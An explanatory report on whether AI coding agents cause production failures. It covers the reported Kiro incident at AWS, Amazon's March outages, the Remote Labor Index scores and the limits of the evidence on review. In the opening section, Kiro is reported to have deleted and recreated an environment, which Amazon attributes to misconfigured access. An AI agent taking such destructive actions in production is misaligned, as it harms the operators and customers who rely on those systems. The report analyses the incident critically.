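In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption at AWS, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated an environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro deleted anything. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can only take a destructive action if its permissions allow it. Amazon has since required review by a colleague for access to production systems.

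If the newspaper's account is right, an agent's action caused the harm, not a fault in AI-written code. Tighter permissions would have prevented it, but reading code the agent wrote before release would not have. Coding benchmarks that run agents in a sandbox do not measure this risk.

In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note seen by the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting the note was written for.

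Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) describes a reported email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about having senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements.

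Outsiders can't determine whether AI-written code caused the incidents, because Amazon has not published its internal reviews. Amazon says bad advice from an AI tool contributed to one outage, but bad advice is not a coding fault or an action by an agent. The evidence doesn't support counting all four incidents as failures of AI-written code, as some coverage did.

Large outages also happen without AI. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its November 2026 outage. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) accepts that but still treats the November failures as a warning about unreviewed code, arguing that even careful human processes let such faults through. That worry is reasonable, but those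 outages don't show how often AI-written code fails.

### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to real work than most benchmarks because it tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators compared each result with a human professional's and counted it as a success if it was at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

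Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. After a sixteenfold rise in just over a year, any claim about what agents can't do on whole projects is likely to become outdated quickly.

Unlike most coding benchmarks, the index compares AI work with a human professional's, and it is based on the finished product rather than a set of tests. But it covers many kinds of remote work besides programming, so 41.3% is not a success rate for software. It also assumes that a person inspects the work on delivery. A client who used every result without checking it would also get the 58.7% that fell short of the professional's standard, although some of those might still be usable. The index doesn't track the work after delivery, when faults like Moltbook's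 would appear.

### What is missing to link scores to failures

To find out whether a higher benchmark score leads to fewer failures in production, researchers would need to know who wrote each change, how often comparable human changes fail, and how much review each change received. No study described here includes all three of these.

It is often unclear whether AI wrote a piece of code, because many tools leave no trace. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the individual changes in Codex's pull requests carry a marker of AI authorship. Unmarked AI-written code gets counted as human-written, which makes the two groups look more alike. If a fifth of the "human" pull requests in their comparison were really AI-written and failed at the agents' rate, the true human failure rate would be about 2.0% instead of 2.3%.

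Comparing the failure rates of agents and humans is fair only if they did similar tasks. People may give agents the simple, well-described jobs and keep the hard ones, which would lower the agents' failure rate. They may also give agents tedious work in messy parts of a project, which would raise it. Comparing changes within one project removes some of these differences, but people still choose which tasks to give to agents.

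Records of review are the weakest part of the evidence. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review, but a person may have read the code before submitting it. Even good records would be hard to interpret. Across all projects, agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer review comments than those that didn't. Within a single project, however, changes with more comments were more likely to need a fix, probably because reviewers comment most on changes that already have problems. Neither pattern shows how many faults reviewers stopped.

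The pull requests in both comparisons with people date from July 2025 or earlier, before the leading models of late 2026 existed. Benchmark scores are for particular models, but the pull request data record only the product, such as Cursor, and not the model it used.
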